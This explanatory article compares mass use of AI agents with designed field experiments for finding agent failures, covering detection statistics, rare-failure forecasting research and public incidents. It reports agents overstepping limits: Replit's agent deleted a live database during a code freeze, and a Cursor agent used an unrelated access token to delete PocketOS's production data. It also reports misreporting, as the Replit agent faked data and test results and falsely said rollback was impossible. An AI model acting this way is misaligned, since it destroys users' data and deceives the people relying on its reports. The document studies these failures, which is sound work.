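# Mass use of AI agents and designed field experiments as ways of finding agent failures

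## What is being compared, and why it is disputed

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending messages or spending money. Tens of millions of people now use one every week to write software, complete tasks on the web or do office work. Agents sometimes delete files they should have kept, make up details, or report a job as finished when it isn't.

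People find out about such failures in two main ways. Customers run into them during ordinary use, and researchers sometimes deliberately put an agent into a live setting and record what it does. Ordinary use now happens on a much larger scale than any experiment, so it is reasonable to ask what experiments still add.

### How agents work

A user asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer, but gives an agent a task to carry out. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studies Codex, an agent made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The paper describes agents as systems that take on multi-step tasks and independently use outside tools, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents.

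Agents generally run in a loop. A program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of them, such as a command to open a file. The program carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or stops to ask the user something. This can take minutes or hours, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

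A coding agent works on the files of a computer. In an example from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a lawyer wants a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The agent might open a few contracts, write the script, run it, read the error message, correct a line, run it again and tell the lawyer that it works. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that a typical session has about four turns, each consisting of an instruction from the user and a chain of actions by the agent. The chain averages around ten actions and sometimes passes a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they did not choose most of the individual steps.

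A browsing agent carries out tasks on web pages, such as finding the cheapest morning train to another city and filling in the booking form. It receives a page as text or as a picture, responds with a click or some typing, and repeats this with each new page until it reaches the payment screen. Websites are built for people, and puzzles meant to keep out bots, limits on the number of requests, and fragile buttons and menus can stop an otherwise capable agent, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, an early product, also tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI began retiring Atlas in July 2026, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, on the day it launched ChatGPT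 Work, a general office agent that OpenAI says can work on a project for hours.

A business agent works inside a company's own systems and under its rules. In OpenAI's (2026) example for its product Presence, a customer has a billing problem. The agent works out what the customer wants, verifies their identity, looks up the account, applies the company's policy and takes an action the company has approved in advance, such as a refund. It passes cases outside the rules to a person. OpenAI uses Presence on its own English-language phone line, where it resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help. Other business agents stop before taking the final action. The sales agent in OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* combines customer records with past proposals to draft a reply, which a person then reviews. This difference affects when failures can be found, because a reviewer can catch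 a wrong draft before it reaches the customer but can find a wrong refund only after the agent has issued it.

### How much people use them

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), dated 2 June, reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers and most of the rest developers. By 21 July the company was reporting 10 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this figure is self-reported and counts weekly users, not paying seats. OpenAI announced more than 35 million at its developer conference in late September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and by mid-October 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gave a figure of more than 40 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*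 (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products, so agent users are only about 3% of the total.

The figures behind the eightfold rise from June to October are not directly comparable, because the June figure covers Codex alone and the later ones add ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app in July, so part of the growth may come from people who already had ChatGPT and tried the agent because it appeared there.

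Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Its 400,000 sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, are only a sample of total use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the company's Codex agent produced 64% of its enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT text output in June 2026.

Agents would take about 1.6 billion actions a week if each of 40 million weekly users ran one session of four turns, with about ten actions per turn. This rough estimate combines figures from two companies' products, and one session a week is surely too low for anyone using an agent 20 hours a week.

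### The terms of the comparison

Mass deployment means that large numbers of customers use agents for their own purposes. In a designed field experiment, researchers put an agent into a live setting, choose the conditions and keep the records. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs did this when they gave a Claude model a small office shop to run.

Kapoor and colleagues use a related term, "open-world evaluations", for tests on a few long, realistic tasks in which researchers read the agent's logs closely instead of computing a score. These overlap with designed field experiments, but they can take place in a sealed-off environment, and their main purpose is to learn what agents can do, with failures as a by-product. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that not every deployment is an evaluation. Anthropic used agents in a real setting to find security holes in the Firefox browser, but the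 aim was to ship fixes.

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, such as breaking an explicit instruction. An incident is a single event in which an agent's action caused harm or nearly did. In July 2025, for example, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to leave things alone. The deletion was an incident, and the failure mode was acting against the instruction. The same failure mode can cause thousands of incidents, and it can also occur in many uses without causing harm, for example because the affected file was unimportant.

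To learn what went wrong, an investigator wants the session log, which records what the user asked, what the agent wrote and which tools it used. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The logs contain the prompts, the agent's replies, every file edit, command and search, and, for some sessions, the model's written reasoning.

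To calculate a failure rate, one needs both a count of failures and the number of uses in which the failure could have happened. The figure of 40 million weekly users doesn't provide the second number for any particular failure. For example, calculating how often agents delete the wrong file would require the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files.

Selection is any process that makes the observed uses or failures differ from all uses or failures. In *SWE-chat*, for example, the developers chose to install a logging tool and work in public code repositories, so they are early adopters. The collection may also lack sessions that users abandoned. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success from 0 to 100 and got a mean of 73.2. They then calculated how the mean would change if a share *a* of all sessions were missing because users abandoned them,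 and each of those sessions deserved a zero. The mean becomes (1 − *a*) × 73.2, which is 65.9 if the missing share is 10% and 51.2 if it is 30%. It is impossible to determine from the collected sessions which share is closer to the truth.

### The case that mass use is enough

A researcher who stages a trial has to think of the setting, the task and the tools, so any surprises must come from within those limits. Millions of customers use agents in settings that no researcher would have thought of. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes that outside developers build applications "for needs we would not have identified ourselves". A university group with a budget for ten runs can't list a model's uses if the company that makes it can't.

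Uses also change quickly. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. They also found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. A trial designed around a typical task from autumn 2025 would have missed much of this.

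Mass use also involves far more sessions than designed experiments do. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on a single experiment in which an agent built and published a phone app, and such experiments often have a sample size of one. Suppose a failure occurs in one session in 100,000. If 40 million people each had one session a week, it would happen about 400 times a week, but it would almost certainly not happen in ten staged trials.

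Customers also check the work, because they know what they asked for and have something to lose. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. No research team could pay for that much supervision. Companies already use such signals to make repairs. OpenAI says that in its product Presence, "production sessions and escalations reveal gaps", and Codex then proposes changes for staff to test and approve. On OpenAI's phone line, this process cut handoffs to human staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and fewer handoffs need not mean fewer failures, since an agent that wrongly closes a case also avoids a handoff. Still, the example shows how fast a company can learn from live use when it holds the records.

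### The case that it is not

People who hold the opposing view accept the numbers but deny that they amount to knowledge. Before anyone can learn from a failure, someone has to notice it, attribute it to the agent and report it, and an investigator has to be able to reconstruct it. Losses at these four steps multiply. If, purely for illustration, only one in ten cases survives each step, the 400 weekly failures above yield 0.04 usable cases a week, or about one every six months.

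There is evidence that noticing failures is an obstacle. In 41% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Users in those sessions accepted 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% for users who shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better output or less scrutiny. They also ran a scanning program over the code and found that these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. A user who only tried out the finished software would usually have seen no sign of these vulnerabilities.

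Whether a failure gets reported depends on who the user is. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions in which they ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. People who give up may well not write a bug report.

Even the developer, who has the logs, sees only part of what happened. Anthropic says it can't observe whether people used the code or threw it away. Its analysis leaves out sessions run without a person at the keyboard, which it calls a substantial share of activity. The analysis also relies on a model's reading of the transcripts to judge success. An agent that convincingly reports unfinished work as done could mislead the user and also cause the model to misclassify the session as a success.

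A designed experiment avoids some of these losses because someone examines what the agent did. In the phone app experiment, the agent succeeded and the app went on sale, but Kapoor and colleagues read the log and found that the agent had also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A customer who got a working app would have had little reason to check. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that others can seldom repeat such a run exactly, and that the transcripts can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), so experimenters may miss something even with a complete record.

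The remaining objection is that mass use reveals a failure only after people have been exposed to it, and more data doesn't change that. With 40 million users, a serious fault can reach a great many of them before the first good report arrives.

### Four jobs that "finding failures" can mean

The dispute arises partly because "finding failures" can refer to four different tasks. An agent that reports unfinished work as done can illustrate all four.

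*Noticing that the failure mode exists* takes a single well-documented case, which can come from one customer with a session log or from one experiment. The size and variety of mass use matter most here, provided that users can see the failure.

*Measuring how often a failure occurs* requires a count, a denominator and some assurance about how the cases were selected. Five hundred complaints mean a rate of 1% if they come from 50,000 sessions and 0.001% if they come from 50 million, and either figure is too low if most victims never noticed the failure. Developers can count sessions, while outsiders usually have only the complaints. An experimenter knows the denominator exactly, but it is small, and twenty runs provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a thousand.

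*Explaining the cause* of a failure takes more than a record of it. The agent may have falsely claimed success because a test was broken, because the instructions were ambiguous, or because it lost track of an earlier step in a long session. To tell these apart, someone has to rerun the task with one condition changed and see whether the false claim goes away. Researchers can design a trial to include these reruns. A customer whose project has moved on usually can't rerun the task, although a developer who kept the log and the files might be able to.

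*Learning of it before harm is done* depends on when a trial is run as much as on its method. A modest trial can achieve this if nobody outside the company has used the model yet. A much better trial a year after release is too late for the people who already rely on the model, but it may still be in time for others, such as hospitals or banks that have not yet given the agent access to their systems.

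## How many uses it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that the uses are independent. The chance that a single use avoids this failure is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* uses all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure per use, *p*, is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 uses produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. The chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 uses.

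The rule also works in reverse. After *n* uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This approximation is rough for fewer than 30 uses. For ten clean runs, the exact formula gives a limit of 26%, so a team that runs an agent ten times and loses no files still can't rule out that it deletes the wrong file one time in four. By the same rule, it takes 3,000 clean runs to claim 99.9% reliability and 300,000 to claim 99.999%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the amount of sampling needed for such estimates prohibitive.

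### From a failure to a usable report

The failure is likely to happen within the 300,000 uses, but people still have to complete the four detection steps, from noticing to reconstruction, before they can learn from it.

These values are invented to show the arithmetic. Users notice 30% of the wrong deletions, attribute half of those to the agent and report 5% of the ones they attribute. An investigator can reconstruct 20% of the reported cases. The fraction of wrong deletions that lead to a usable report is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0015. Usable reports arrive at a rate of *p* × 0.0015 per use, so a 95% chance of getting one takes 3/(*p* × 0.0015), or 200 million uses. At 40 million sessions a week, that takes five weeks, and the agent deletes the wrong file about 2,000 times in that period.

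With the same invented values, other failure rates give the following results:

| Failure rate | Uses for a 95% chance that it happens | Uses for a 95% chance of a usable report | Time needed at 40 million sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 200,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 200 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 20 billion | almost 10 years |

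Mass use is much better at revealing conspicuous failures than inconspicuous ones of the same frequency. If the agent wiped a whole database, for example, every user would notice, and perhaps half of those who blamed the agent would report it. With the other two values unchanged, the product rises to 0.05, and a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take only 6 million uses to find, or about a day.

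In a fully logged experiment, all four values are close to 1 if someone reads the logs carefully. Researchers can also choose conditions that make the failure more likely. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files mostly when the disk is full and the instructions don't say which files matter. If it does so in 1 run in 100 under those conditions, about 300 runs are enough. These would cost $300,000 if each run cost $1,000, the amount Kapoor and colleagues spent on their phone app experiment, but a simple file-handling task should be far cheaper.

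This advantage depends on guessing the right conditions. If the failure rate under the chosen conditions is still 1 in 100,000, 300 runs have only a 0.3% chance of producing the failure.

An experiment like this also doesn't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use. That requires multiplying the experiment's 1 in 100 by the share of real sessions that meet the conditions, which has to come from records of real use. If 1 session in 1,000 has a full disk and vague instructions, these cases account for 1 wrong deletion per 100,000 sessions.

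### When more uses don't help

If any detection step has a value of zero, the product is zero no matter how many uses there are. The security vulnerabilities that Baumann and colleagues found with a scanning program are close to this case, because even a billion more people trying the finished software would be unlikely to reveal them.

The number of relevant uses can also be zero. An agent might make a dangerous mistake only when it can change a hospital's drug orders. If no hospital has given an agent that permission, 40 million people using agents for other work provide no evidence about that mistake. Researchers could test for it by building a mock ordering system and letting an agent change the orders.

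The formula also assumes that uses are independent, but users often resemble one another, and one person's sessions resemble each other even more. If 1 software project in 1,000 relies on an old database system, and an agent destroys data in 1% of the sessions on those projects, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 300,000 independent sessions would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. But if all 300,000 sessions come from the same 100 projects, the chance falls to about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of those projects uses the old system.

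Mass use has the advantage here because it covers far more projects than a research team could collect. It still doesn't cover the projects of groups that haven't adopted agents yet. Uses of an old model version are also weaker evidence about a new one, since an update can change *p* for everybody on the same day.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can use a list of known cases to estimate what is missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one method for this to break codes during the Second World War. Suppose someone sorts 200 agent incidents by type and finds 16 types with exactly one incident each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 16/200, or 8%.

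If we remove one incident from the list at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199 is 16 in 200. The next incident will be compared with 200 incidents instead of 199, so its chance of being a new type should be about the same.

With only 200 incidents, the estimate could be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved for *N* independent samples. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80/*N*). For 200 incidents this is 36 percentage points, so the bound alone doesn't rule out a true value of 44%. For 9,000 incidents it falls to about 5 points. The typical error should be smaller than these worst-case limits.

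Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks. He treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as an animal caught in a forest. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates had reasonably low bias, even though the samples weren't independent because the fuzzer based new inputs on earlier ones.

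But a fuzzer records every behaviour it is set up to detect, while an incident list contains only what people noticed and reported. For such a list, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next *reported* incident will be of a new type. That chance could be very low even if users are overlooking dozens of other types. The estimate also depends on how narrowly someone defines the types, because narrower definitions produce more types with only one incident.

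Capture-recapture estimates the number of incidents instead of the chance of a new type. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For incidents, two independent lists replace the two catches. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total would be 200 (60 × 40/12). The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be missing from both.

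This only works if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Public lists of AI incidents don't meet this condition. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, the databases rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that never reach the news and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 400 incidents, the press covers 100 of them, and both lists draw only on the press. Lists of 60 and 40 taken at random from those 100 would share about 24. The formula then gives 60 × 40/24 = 100, which is the number the press covered and leaves out the other 300. The shared source makes the overlap too big, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too small.

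Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use patient or police records to count people with drug problems. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, show that the standard models can be seriously biased when one source refers people to another. A review of French health data, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two depend on each other. For AI incidents, the third source would have to come from outside the news, such as bug reports or a developer's own logs.

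Matching entries between databases is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which tends to record composite stories alongside single events. If two entries describe the same event and nobody matches them, the measured overlap is too small and the estimate is too large. Press coverage makes the estimate too small, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

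### Drug safety as a measured parallel

Medicine has a similar division between small designed studies and large-scale use. Companies test a new drug on a limited number of patients, and after approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects. Researchers have measured how many cases these reports miss.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers collected data intensively to find the adverse reactions in a group of patients, so that these could be compared with the reports that reached the official system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

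Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off, is hard to overlook, but only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national reporting programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian centre where staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, so reporting rates depend heavily on local practice.

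The median of 94% means that about 6% of reactions get reported. This roughly covers the first three detection steps, since a doctor has to notice a reaction and suspect the drug before reporting it. In the file-deletion example, the invented values for those steps multiply to 0.75%, an eighth of that. Replacing them with 6%, and keeping the 20% for cases that investigators can reconstruct, reduces the 200 million uses to 25 million. It isn't clear which figure is closer for agents. Doctors have medical training and an official place to send reports, and many agent users have no equivalent. But an agent's developer may have a log of the entire session, while nobody has a complete record of what happened inside a patient.

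Drug regulators also distinguish between learning that a reaction exists and measuring how often it occurs. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports. If a reaction is known only from such reports, companies should apply the rule of three to the patients they studied. With 3,000 patients and no cases, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. That limit can greatly exaggerate the risk, since the true rate might be 1 in a million, but the number of patients is known.

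Showing that agents caused a failure also takes a designed comparison. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed 1,250 patients who received the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected around 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. People also lose files and break software without an agent's help, so a count of losses among agent users can't show how many the agents caused.

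### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Another approach is to look for signs of a rare failure in a test too small to produce the failure itself. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried this with chat models by estimating the probability that each prompt would get a harmful answer. They either sampled the same prompt many times or used the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer to each prompt. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 would pass most such tests, but its 0.1% probability of a harmful answer is still useful evidence.

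These probabilities make the formula at the start of this section more realistic. If the prompts have different probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with high probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on those.

The method takes the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and converts each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). It then plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reason to expect a nearly straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts rarer than any in the test. For example, a test of 1,000 prompts can be used to forecast how dangerous the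 worst of 100,000 is likely to be.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the average forecast error was 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

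In all of these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same artificial source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation they give is that deployment can contain a rare kind of prompt that the small sample lacks. If 1 prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. No method of extrapolation can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

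Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until its worst scores fall closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer. Another remedy is to use more representative prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI does this by replaying real conversations.

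Models generate text partly at random, so other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often chance alone leads to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

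To avoid so many attempts, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

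Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate back to the original. This method needs up to 30 times fewer runs than direct testing. A reader of their post pointed out that if the less safe version insults users with one word and the original tends to use another, the extrapolation tracks the first word and underestimates how often the original insults people. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, put more of their samples into half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure, without using an altered model.

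In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of the rarest events so far, down to 1 in a billion. They motivate the work with the example of an agent that deletes a production database, but their experiments measure properties of text from two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters.

Applying these methods to real agents will be hard. Importance sampling multiplies together a correction factor for every word the model writes, and Yang and colleagues note that even modest differences at each step can accumulate and make the estimate unstable. An agent may write many thousands of words in a session, and its actions also depend on websites and files that change between runs. All these methods also require the failure to be defined in advance, so they can estimate how often an agent deletes the wrong file only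 if someone has already thought to check for it.

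## Incidents that reached the public, starting with the Replit database deletion

In the best-known agent failure, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software company founders. He was posting about the service as he tried it out.

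### What happened at Replit

On 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The next day, however, he complained that the agent kept hiding bugs by creating fake data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, an automatic check of one small part of a program.

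Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody, including the agent, was to change the software. He posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session, so he seems to have noticed the problem when he returned to the project. The agent told him that it had deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He posted screenshots on X on 18 July.

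The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered because a rollback (returning a project to an earlier saved state) didn't cover databases. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. He tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day.

The agent could reach the live records because Replit used a single database for both development and the finished app. Professional developers usually work on a separate copy, where a mistaken deletion does little harm. In its account of the incident, SaaStr admits that it never imagined development and the finished app would share a database.

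Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saw the posts on Friday morning and contacted Lemkin that same morning. He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Over the weekend the company began giving apps separate databases for development and live use. It also announced better rollbacks and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's current documentation describes a separate live database for every published app.

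### What the account rests on

News reports often told all this as one story, but its parts have different support:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin, the agent and Replit's chief executive |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin, and the agent's messages in his screenshots |
| The agent created fake reports and 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin |
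| The database held 1,206 executives and 1,196 or more companies | The agent, later repeated by SaaStr |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent alone, and it was wrong |
| The data came back | Lemkin and Replit |
| The agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty | The agent alone, later repeated by SaaStr |

The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent wrote, but not that it was true. The precise record counts, for example, come from a message by an agent that had been making up data. They may well be right, since Lemkin's company later used them too, but nobody seems to have published an independent count.

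Some of Lemkin's own claims are also unclear. He said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The Register places the quotation right after its mention of the fictional people, while SaaStr says the eleven warnings were about the code freeze. Accounts of the recovery differ as well. Lemkin credited the rollback, Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, and SFist reported that Replit had confirmed a restoration from backup. These could all describe the same operation.

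Masad confirmed only part of the story that spread. He wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He wrote only that the company had heard the complaint about the freeze. According to The Stack, Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also considered "production" too grand a word for a project built in a few days to test a tool, and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that rollbacks cover databases. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it told him the data was gone.

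### Why "panicked" is not evidence of a cause

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said it had, apologised and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in front of it. That text normally includes the earlier messages and the results of its commands, but not the internal calculations that led to a command. Lemkin had already called the deletion a violation in his question, and people who apologise for such mistakes often write that they panicked, so the model could have written that it panicked whatever the cause was. It also made a confident but false statement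 about rollback in the same conversation, which is another reason not to rely on its account.

As part of its explanation, the agent wrote that it had reacted to empty database queries. A session log would show whether any queries came back empty before the deletion. Showing that the empty results caused the deletion would require rerunning the agent on the restored project, with empty results in some runs and normal results in others.

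### A trial with an audience

Lemkin acted more like an experimenter than a customer who just wants an app, although people often cite the Replit case as an example of what ordinary use reveals. He set out to see what the tool could do, numbered his days, and saved and published the agent's messages. But unlike a designed field experiment, his trial had no conditions fixed in advance and no complete public log.

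The case is so well documented partly because he habitually narrated everything. He also had followers in the software business, and Replit's chief executive replied within days. Someone building a stock list for a small shop might have believed the agent about the rollback and started again, without anyone else hearing of it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion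 took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on X. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable.

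Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got all its data back. He prints the same deletion command as Crane and confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine. The PocketOS case is better supported than the Replit one in an important respect, because a company that made neither the agent nor the model confirmed these details. Railway did have its own reputation to protect, though.

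The two accounts disagree about the design of Railway's service. Crane writes that every token gave full access and that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's setup process made it easy to create one that was too broad. He adds that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

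Crane also asked this agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession, but like the word "panicked", it is the agent's own account of its behavior. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat details that came from the chatbot with caution. There is evidence for the command and the token apart from the agent's account, but not for why it chose to delete anything.

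Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, as it already did for deletions made by hand on its website. Railway and Replit could make such repairs without knowing why an agent acted as it did, because a delay or a separate database limits the damage whatever the cause. But Replit's repair protected only Replit's users, and nine months later a different agent destroyed a live database on another company's servers.

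### Grigorev's course website

Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised that it was destroying the live version, including a database with years of course material. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

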